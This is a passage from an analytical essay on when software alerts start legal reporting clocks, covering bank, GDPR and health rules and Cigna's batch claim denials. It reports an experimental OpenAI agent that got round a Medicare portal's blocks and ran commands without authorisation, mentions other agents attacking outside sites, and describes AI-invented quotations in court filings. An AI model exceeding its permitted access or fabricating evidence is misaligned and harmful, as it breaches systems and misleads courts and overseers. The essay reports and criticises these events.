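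A classifier that is right 99 times in 100 would give police good reason to ask for a warrant. But its error rate would be ten million times the one-in-a-billion figure Newsom cited when he held that police did not need a warrant.

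## Bank alerts and the Medicare portal: when a machine's record starts the clock

American internet companies must report illegal images once they have "actual knowledge" of them, and the court in Luke Wilson's case did not have to decide whether a software match is enough when nobody has opened the file. Laws that set a reporting deadline in days have to settle this, because the count must start on a particular day. If software raises an alert on 1 March and a person works out what it means on 20 March, a 30-day deadline falls on either 31 March or 19 April. Under American banking law, it falls on the later date. European data protection law and American health privacy law use other tests, and the choice of test would have mattered a great deal after an OpenAI program broke into an Australian government website in June 2026.

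### When a bank's thirty days begin

A bank in the United States must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves money laundering or certain other crimes. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Under FinCEN's regulation, the bank has 30 calendar days from the "initial detection" of facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect at first.

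The federal bank regulators state in their joint examination manual that the 30 days begin only once somebody has carried out an appropriate review and concluded that the transaction is suspicious. A software alert does not start the 30 days, because initial detection is not "the moment a transaction is highlighted for review". An inheritance or a house purchase can look odd to monitoring software and still be innocent. FinCEN had published guidance to this effect by October 2000.

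Suppose the bank's software raises an alert on 1 March about cash deposits into a student's account. Ana reviews the account and concludes on 20 March that the deposits are suspicious. The report is due on 19 April, or on 19 May if the bank has no suspect. If the deadline had been counted from the alert instead, the report would have been due on 31 March, leaving Ana 11 days. A bank with a long queue would then be tempted to report every alert unread, which would make the useful reports harder to find.

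According to the manual, the period starts when the bank, during its review, "knows or has reason to suspect" that the activity is reportable. The bank cannot choose to start it on the date it formally reaches a conclusion. If Ana read a message on 8 March in which the student admitted to moving money for a drug dealer, an examiner could reasonably count from that day, which would make the report due on 7 April even if Ana closed her review on 20 March.

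In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators published answers to common questions about these reports. They did not change the guidance on alerts but confirmed that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file. A bank that keeps no record of such a decision may struggle to prove later that anyone considered a particular alert.

### What stops a bank from leaving alerts unread

If the deadline depends on a human conclusion, a bank could try to avoid it by never reviewing its alerts. Under the manual, banks should therefore complete their reviews within a reasonable time, which varies with the circumstances. Banks must also run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, independent testing and trained staff, and examiners check whether the bank has enough people to handle its alerts. An unread alert does not start the 30 days, but a backlog of them is evidence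 that the programme has failed.

FinCEN applied this reasoning to U.S. Bank in 2018, when it fined the bank $185 million. The bank had capped the number of alerts its software could raise, partly to match the number of staff available to review them. In its own tests, the bank had found many transactions below the cut-off that deserved a report, and it then stopped testing. In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. FinCEN said he had failed to prevent the violations although subordinates had warned him about the caps.

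The people FinCEN held responsible had designed or overseen the system, as Wills had at Captain Cook College. No reviewer knew about the transactions below the cut-off, but that did not matter because the complaint was that the bank had made sure nobody would know about them.

### Two tests for a data breach

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires the organisation that controls personal data to notify the regulator of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers an organisation aware when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data.

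An alert about a possible intrusion does not usually provide that certainty. The Board allows a short investigation, which must begin promptly, and the organisation does not yet count as aware while it is under way. The Board also expects organisations to have measures for detecting breaches. If the facts are still incomplete after 72 hours, Article 33 lets the organisation send what it has and supply the rest later.

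Under the GDPR, a company can be treated as aware of a data breach that nobody in the company knew about. In 2020 the Irish regulator fined Twitter's Irish subsidiary 450,000 euros over a software bug that had made private tweets public. Staff at the American parent company had recognised a potential data breach by 3 January 2019, but because of a mistake in their internal procedure, the subsidiary's data protection officer didn't hear about it until 7 January. The subsidiary notified the regulator the next day. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January, because it would have known then if the procedure had worked.

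The American health privacy rule, which covers hospitals, insurers and similar bodies, goes further. It treats a breach as discovered on the first day when anyone in the workforce or any agent, other than the person who committed it, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The organisation must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. In its commentary, the US health department said that this period begins when the incident is first known, even if it is still unclear whether the incident legally counts as a breach.

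This is constructive knowledge, and it is wider than imputation under section 5.03 of the Restatement. Like the German file rule, the health rule penalises an organisation that fails to look, but it applies directly to a reporting duty that regulators can enforce. It treats only the organisation as having discovered the breach, not a nurse who ignored an alert or her colleagues.

Suppose a hospital's software raises an alert on 1 March about a copied patient file, and a security analyst confirms the breach on 20 March. Under the GDPR, the hospital would have until 23 March to report the breach, if 19 days still counted as a short investigation, which is doubtful. Under the American rule, the clock would start on 1 March if a diligent analyst would have read the alert that day, and the hospital would have to tell patients by 30 April at the latest. The American rule has the stricter test for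 when the clock starts, but its deadline is later because it allows 60 days rather than three.

### A question about skin medicines

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes the company's statement at length, the model had trouble finding the answer and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

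The model was working as an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). It then tried a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "found a way around those blocks" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). This happened on 18 June in the United States, between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia.

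The agent ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI and the Australian government both say they found no evidence of access to patients' records.

### What the logs held and who read them

OpenAI kept enough information about its tests to reconstruct the episode weeks later, including the task, the commands and the files. OpenAI's account mentions no alert in June. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review, which suggests that its June monitoring did not.

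OpenAI began reviewing earlier tests after its agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of runs, more than humans could read unaided. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. By October OpenAI was using its own models to help search about 50 petabytes of data, on around 7,000 dedicated processors and costing more than 500,000 US dollars a day (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). This raises the bank's question again, because a model may mark a run as suspicious some time before a person reads it.

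On 10 September, 29 days after the date of the internal record, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, and that there was no evidence it had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated that there was no such evidence. But OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Either the company learned more from its records after sending the email, or it used the word "credentials" differently in the email and the statement.

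Services Australia was slow to learn of the intrusion too. Its own systems had not alerted it, and Albanese said investigators would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address for security tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team first saw it at 2.12 pm the next day, during an inbox check that was meant to be daily. The team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

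Agency law would impute the security team's knowledge of the intrusion to OpenAI from August at the latest. It would not impute that knowledge to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, because it imputes an agent's knowledge only to the principal, which here is OpenAI. Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, about a week before the email arrived (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). OpenAI would be treated as knowing about the intrusion at the time of that meeting, but whether Altman knew depends on whether someone had told him.

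### The three clocks applied to OpenAI

None of the three rules applied to the intrusion. OpenAI is not a bank, the breach rules bind the organisations responsible for the data, not intruders, and there was no sign that personal data had been exposed. The table uses Australian dates and shows what would have happened if each rule had required OpenAI to notify Australia.

| Rule | When the clock would start | Deadline | Email of 10 September |
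|---|---|---|---|
| US bank reports | 12 August, when the team had recorded the intrusion | 11 September | One day early |
| GDPR | 12 August, if the team was reasonably certain | 15 August | 26 days late |
| US health rule, if diligence meant live monitoring | 19 June | 18 August | 23 days late |
| US health rule, if diligence meant only the later review | 12 August | 11 October | Within the outer limit |

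The first result may not hold, because the team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August but may have done so earlier. If a reviewer had reached the same conclusion before 11 August, the email would have been late even under the bank rule.

Under the GDPR, OpenAI could have argued that it was still investigating. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". But the email would have been on time only if OpenAI had lacked reasonable certainty until 7 September, more than three weeks after recording the incident, and an investigation of that length would be hard to call short.

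Only the health rule could reach back to June, and its result depends on what diligence required then. OpenAI was able to build monitoring to catch such activity after July, which is some evidence that it could have done so earlier, but doesn't prove that a careful company would have done so before the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI was giving an experimental model live internet access without its usual safeguards, which is a good reason to watch the model more closely than a finished product.

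The AI agent's record of its actions would not start the clock under any of these rules. The health rule refers to agents, but only in the legal sense, which does not cover software. The model processed every refusal and every command, but that did not make anyone at OpenAI aware of them.

### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Asked why it had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the intrusion as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He agreed that the breach might never have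 come to light without OpenAI's email.

The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Albanese had already complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. The delay left the portal online with a vulnerability that Kwon himself described as "not super-sophisticated". Anyone else could have found it during the 34 days between OpenAI's internal record and the evening Services Australia took the portal down.

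OpenAI did not need all the facts to warn Services Australia about a vulnerability in its server. Waiting for better facts is reasonable, since a false alarm can waste an agency's time, but after four weeks the email may still have been wrong about the credentials. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). Article 33 of the GDPR has required much the same of European organisations since 2018.

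OpenAI was setting its own deadlines at the time. On 5 September it admitted not disclosing an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, and it promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Five days later it emailed Services Australia about the Medicare portal. By 18 September an Australian ministerial adviser was passing on news reports that OpenAI would publicly disclose incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the longer period had run from 12 August, it would have ended on 28 August. But if the period starts when OpenAI considers an incident ready, OpenAI controls the start date.

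Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and triggers an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not. With this system, the company had told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another intrusion. At the same hearing, Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, said his company would notify the authorities within days or sooner. Anthropic had searched its records and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Both companies supported a mandatory reporting law.

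### No Australian rule required the email

Australia's Privacy Act requires notification of some data breaches, but the duty falls on the organisation that holds the personal information, which in this case was Services Australia, not OpenAI. The duty also applies only if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, and neither side found that the model had accessed any personal information. The briefing that Services Australia's minister received on 18 September therefore described the breach as having no regulatory implications. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains that companies whose AI agents caused such an intrusion could decide for themselves whether to disclose it.

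Australia's Privacy Act offers another way to treat an alert. An organisation with reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach must take all reasonable steps to assess it within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe that such a breach occurred, it must notify as soon as practicable. The 30-day limit restricts how long the organisation can put off reaching a conclusion, whereas American bank guidance sets only a general standard of reasonable time. Such a deadline still needs enforcing. Australia's national auditors found that Services Australia missed the 30-day limit in both 2022–23 and 2023–24. They also found that it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches in the required time between July 2019 and June 2025 (IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*).

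It is unclear whether OpenAI broke Australian criminal law. HeadTopics reports that the agent's access broke no current law, but the federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Marles had said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. The basic federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that of OpenAI if nobody there knew about the access until August.

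### Australia's plan to fill the gap

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but did not publish the review. One recommendation is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for intrusions by AI agents, and another is legal protection for companies that report in good time (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). The recommendations did not create a duty or give a start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

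The drafters will have to decide when the reporting period starts. Of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email, 54 passed before the date of OpenAI's internal record. A duty to report within 72 hours of becoming aware would have shortened only the last 29 days. It would also give a company some reason to delay searching its logs, unless the law separately required monitoring.

A monitor that watches billions of runs will raise many false alarms, so starting the clock at the first alert would create the problem that bank regulators wanted to avoid. The Privacy Act's approach would probably work better, with one deadline for a person to assess an alert and another for reporting a confirmed intrusion. The company would have to log when the monitor raised each alert and when a person opened it, so that the regulator could enforce the first deadline.

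The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a developer would commit if its AI model did harm that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the suggested wording, a company could be guilty even if none of its staff knew what the model was doing. Prosecutors would look at what the company had done beforehand, such as whether it had restricted the model's internet access and whether anyone would have received an alarm at the time.

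## Doctors and lawyers who signed: what an approval says about the person who gave it

Under American banking rules, a 30-day period starts when a person reaches a conclusion, not when the software raises an alert. The rules are based on the assumption that someone who records a conclusion has considered the facts, which is wrong if people simply accept the software's proposals. Patients have sued the health insurer Cigna over reports that its doctors approved whatever its software proposed, and judges have punished lawyers who signed court papers without reading them.

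What people assert by signing depends on the document. Someone who signs for a parcel confirms that it arrived, not that the contents are intact. A doctor who signs a letter refusing to pay for a test as "not medically necessary" tells the patient that a doctor has considered the case. If she never looked at it, she knows that this is untrue, even if she has no idea that the refusal is wrong.

Suppose the bank relabels its approval button "I have checked the risk score and approve this transfer", and the reviewer clicks it without opening the second screen. She still has no actual knowledge that the score was 91, but she has knowingly made a false statement about her own work. Proof that she never saw the score would also prove that the statement was false. If the button reads only "Approve", what she asserted depends on her instructions and on what the people relying on her could reasonably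 expect.

### How Cigna's doctors rejected claims in batches

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system handled bills for care that patients had already received, typically costing a few hundred dollars.

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
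2. Software compared each claim with the list and picked out the mismatches.
3. Medical directors, who are doctors employed by Cigna, received these claims in batches and rejected them with an electronic signature, without opening the patients' files.
4. Cigna sent each patient a refusal signed by a medical director.

According to documents, Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and added that fifty claims took about ten seconds.

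Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the patients refused. Cigna would not pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor opened his file but upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied nobody care. In court, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an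 "algorithm".

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed its refusals. He defended the system by saying that its list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. That may justify the refusals, but it does not address the complaint of a patient who was promised a doctor's decision.

### A doctor who only pushes the button

Six patients sued Cigna in July 2023 in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The 300,000 refusals and the 1.2 seconds therefore appear in the order as allegations, and no court has found them accurate.

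The patients alleged that their insurance policies promised a medical director's decision on whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd held that the promise could not mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Drozd thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. European data protection guidance also disregards human review that is only nominal.

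Neither conclusion depends on what a doctor knew about a patient. If the allegations are true, Cigna broke its promise even when the refusal was medically correct.

| Claim against Cigna | Result in March 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of the refused benefits | Dismissed for all six patients | They had not identified the policy terms that entitled them to payment |
| Breach of duty under the federal benefits statute | Continued for three | They alleged that an algorithm decided in place of a medical director |
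| Unfair competition under California law | Continued for two | They alleged that no licensed professional decided |

The order did settle one factual dispute, finding that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produced a separate letter and that none existed for these three. The three patients offered no contrary evidence, so Drozd dismissed them from the two legal claims about PxDx.

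Another patient, Randall Rentsch, received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he said he learned only from the 2023 article that Cigna was using it on his claims. The claim under the federal benefits statute was subject to the same "actual knowledge" time limit as in *Sulyma*. Drozd held that the letter might have given Rentsch constructive knowledge but did not establish actual knowledge, so he let the claim continue. The time limit on the California claim ran from when a reasonable person would have discovered the facts, and because of the letter, that claim was too late.

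The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

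Both defendants in the California case are Cigna companies, so the court will not decide whether any medical director is personally liable. Medical regulators can still investigate doctors who work for insurers. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board could investigate an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve gall bladder surgery, because his refusal was a medical decision. A PxDx doctor under a similar investigation might reply that she made no medical decision and only released what the software had selected. That argument could help her with the board, but it would support the patients' case against her employer.

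### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

Patients and their families make a similar complaint against UnitedHealth in Minnesota. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* allege that the company relied on these estimates to stop paying while patients still needed care. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

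The complaint alleges that more than 90% of patients' appeals succeed, and it uses this figure as the tool's error rate. But it alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and about 180 successes, and we would know nothing about the other 99,800 refusals. If one in ten of those were wrong, the error rate for all refusals would be about 10%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is likely far too high. An appeal can also succeed because of records that the first reviewer never received. But a sick patient with a good case may lack the energy to appeal, so the low number of appeals does not show that the refusals were right.

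The plaintiffs also allege that naviHealth told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. For a predicted stay of twenty days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, she could give one patient an extra week only if other patients left early. Either way, employees had a reason to agree with the prediction even when it was wrong.

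Suppose the software proposes stopping payment for many patients and one proposal in ten is wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong proposals and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. The share of wrong decisions among those she approves is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 2.3\%.$$

If she approves everything, the share stays at 10%, and her approval gives no more reason to trust the decision than the software's proposal did. However, the allegation about the 1% target concerns employees who managed patients' stays, and does not by itself show how the doctors who signed the refusals reached their decisions.

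The plaintiffs belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of their state-law claims. He let the contract claims continue and later confirmed that they cover only breaches of the plan documents (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). Those documents stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026), so the central question is close to the one in the Cigna case.

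On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*), including internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement (Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The amendment concerned damages. UnitedHealth wanted to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits claims that would in effect change a price a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs had objected that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

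None of these rulings decides whether nH Predict replaced clinicians' decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists three companies and up to fifty unidentified parties as defendants, so this case also names no doctor.

### California's rule on who must decide

The California provision in the Cigna case bars any "individual, other than a licensed physician" or other competent professional, from refusing care as medically unnecessary. Software is not an individual, so an insurer could argue that the provision restricts only people. Cigna argued instead that its doctors had made the decisions.

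SB 1120, a California law in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may make that determination, and they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Under this wording, a doctor who signs a batch of files without opening them has not made a valid determination, even if her employer calls it one.

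The duty falls on the insurer, and a health plan that wilfully breaks it can commit a crime. A patient does not have to show that the doctor knew the refusal was wrong. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so an insurer could dispute what counts as considering a file. The law also does not stop software from approving claims automatically, which is sensible because an automatic approval deprives no patient of care.

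The federal benefits statute overrides many state laws that affect employers' health plans, but it makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance. Drozd applied that exception to California's older provision, reasoning that customers could no longer accept decisions by "anyone or anything" other than a licensed professional in return for a lower premium. The same reasoning should protect SB 1120, except where employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because states cannot treat those plans as insurance.

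### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a paper and presents it to the court certifies that she has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". She also certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after that inquiry, she has no improper purpose, her legal arguments have a proper basis, and her factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after investigation.

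The test is objective. In one ruling in Charlotin's database, a court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for citing an invented case and invented quotations. It held that using AI does not reduce the duty to inquire and that good faith is no defence. But the rule does not punish every error. If a lawyer questions a witness properly and he deceives her, her certificate was true when she gave it, even though her filing contained false facts. An invented case is different because she could have caught it by looking it up.

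The committee that revised Rule 11 in 1983 told judges that what is reasonable may depend on how much time the signer had, and on whether she had to rely on her client for the facts or on another lawyer. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for a breach by one of its lawyers. This resembles imputation, but it makes the firm responsible without treating it as knowing anything.

In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same standard to a client who had signed. A directory publisher accused a rival of copying ten entries in which the publisher had planted mistakes. After an hour of phone calls, the judge's law clerk found that nine of the ten contained no mistake. The Court held that the publisher had to make a reasonable inquiry before signing, and that honest belief was not enough. Under today's Rule 11, only lawyers and people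 who represent themselves certify what they file, so a court may need another rule to punish a client who has a lawyer.

### The declaration that neither signer nor lawyer checked

*Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center* involved such a client. Dr Pauliah was suing the medical centre, which had asked Judge Carlton Reeves to decide the case without a trial. To show that there were factual disputes to try, Pauliah signed a declaration, a written statement used in place of testimony, and his lawyer, Begley, relied on it in his argument. The declaration was more than forty pages long and contained several invented quotations from witnesses, with false references to the transcripts. Reeves wrote that AI had produced false facts, rather than the false legal citations that courts were used to.

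At a hearing, the two men blamed each other, according to the passages of the order quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Multiple Fabricated Quotations from the Depositions in the Case* (2026). Begley said each of them had drafted about half of the declaration. Pauliah said he had written only two or three paragraphs, a claim Reeves called "preposterous". Pauliah admitted that he had used AI for at least part of the declaration and had signed it without reviewing it. Begley accepted that he was responsible for reviewing whatever his client prepared.

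On 30 December 2025, after ruling for the medical centre, Reeves sanctioned both men (*AI sanction cases archive* (2025)). He did not have to establish who had drafted each paragraph, because in his view neither man was "blameless". Begley had to pay the other side's lawyers $4,000 and take a course on AI errors, and Pauliah had to pay them $1,000.

The hearing was under Rule 56(h), which covers declarations submitted in bad faith. Bad faith is harder to prove than an inadequate inquiry under Rule 11. The decision suggests that signing a declaration unread can be bad faith even if the signer does not know which quotations are false. Pauliah knew he had used AI and had not reviewed the result, yet he presented it as his own evidence. His and Begley's failure to take responsibility at the hearing probably counted against both of them.

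Pauliah should have read the declaration before he signed it, and his lawyer, Begley, should have read it before he filed it. Suppose that each would miss one invented quotation in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. Both would then miss only one in a hundred. But if each skips the reading because he relies on the other, every invented quotation reaches the judge. Excusing each man because he relied on the other would therefore remove the benefit of having two checks.

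Reeves did not need to impute one man's knowledge to the other to reach this result, because each man answered for his own failure to check. A lawyer is his client's agent, so agency law could have imputed Begley's knowledge to Pauliah, but it would not have imputed Pauliah's use of AI to Begley.

### Signers who did not know about the AI

Judge Sharion Aycock applied similar reasoning to lawyers on both sides of another Mississippi case on 8 June 2026 (Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*). Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI to draft briefs without verifying the results, and a local lawyer who signed the briefs without reading them. The local lawyers had not known about the AI, but according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*, Aycock removed all four lawyers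 from the case. She warned of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp" (Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*).

The local lawyers paid $1,000 each. The two who had used AI paid $2,500 and $3,500, and Aycock barred them from appearing in her district for two years. Not knowing that AI had been used did not excuse the local lawyers, but it probably reduced their penalty. In *Pauliah* the person who admitted using AI paid less than his lawyer, presumably because a lawyer has professional duties that a client does not.

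In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court publicly reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a former government lawyer. The court stated that he "knowingly submitted" a brief with invented quotations, and that the errors arose because he used AI without verifying its work. These statements are consistent if "knowingly" means that he knew he had not verified the brief, whether or not he knew that a particular quotation was false. The court relied on its inherent power to punish abuse of its proceedings. It would ordinarily have imposed a heavier penalty, but it took into account the professional consequences he had already suffered.

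### When there is no time to check

Lawyers usually have some control over how much work they take on, while an employee may have to clear a queue at a speed her employer sets. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report a fixed quota, but one director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing them properly, at five minutes each, would have taken about 10,000 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work.

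The doctor's workload is a good defence to the complaint that she should have checked every file, since no reasonable standard can require the impossible. It is a weaker defence to the complaint that she signed as though she had exercised medical judgement, because she could still tell that the files were unread. She could have refused to sign or asked Cigna to change the letters. She might have lost her job for doing so, which is a reason to punish her less severely than her employer and to be wary of making her a moral crumple zone for a process she did not design.

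Rule 11 takes the available time into account, but a lawyer with too many cases has less excuse because they can ask the court for more time or refuse new work. In *Pauliah*, reading a forty-page declaration and comparing its quotations with the transcripts was tedious but possible.

A quota also strengthens the case against the employer. The managers who read the scorecards would know how quickly doctors were signing, and the law would impute that knowledge to the company. They would not need to know that any particular refusal was wrong, just as Wills at Captain Cook College did not need to know about any particular student. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that some executives thought the system might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers had approved it. If that is true, Cigna considered the risk before using the system, though the legal advice would be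 some evidence of good faith.

The best argument for Cigna is cost. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests themselves. Paying all the small claims would avoid that expense but raise premiums. If checking every file costs too much, it may be reasonable for an insurer to let software apply a published list of covered tests, where the law allows it. But the refusal letter should then state that software found a mismatch and that no doctor opened the file. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal, and more might appeal if they knew that no doctor had looked at their case.

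## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: an alert, a review team and a decision not to report

The patients suing Cigna say its doctors signed refusals without opening a file. At OpenAI, staff did look at a ChatGPT account that the company's software had flagged for violence in June 2025. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Survivors, victims' families and the province are now suing OpenAI. Because staff looked at the account, the dispute is about what the reviewers learned, whether somebody overruled them and whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

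### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The company's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the user's account and that people had then reviewed it. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

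The Logic, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), by two McGill University researchers, says the software had flagged her conversations several times.

According to WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators.

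In the table, "admitted" means OpenAI has confirmed the fact, and "alleged" means plaintiffs assert it in court papers and no court has made a finding on it.

| When | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flagged the account | Admitted |
| June 2025 | The software's label mentioned gun violence and planning | Alleged |
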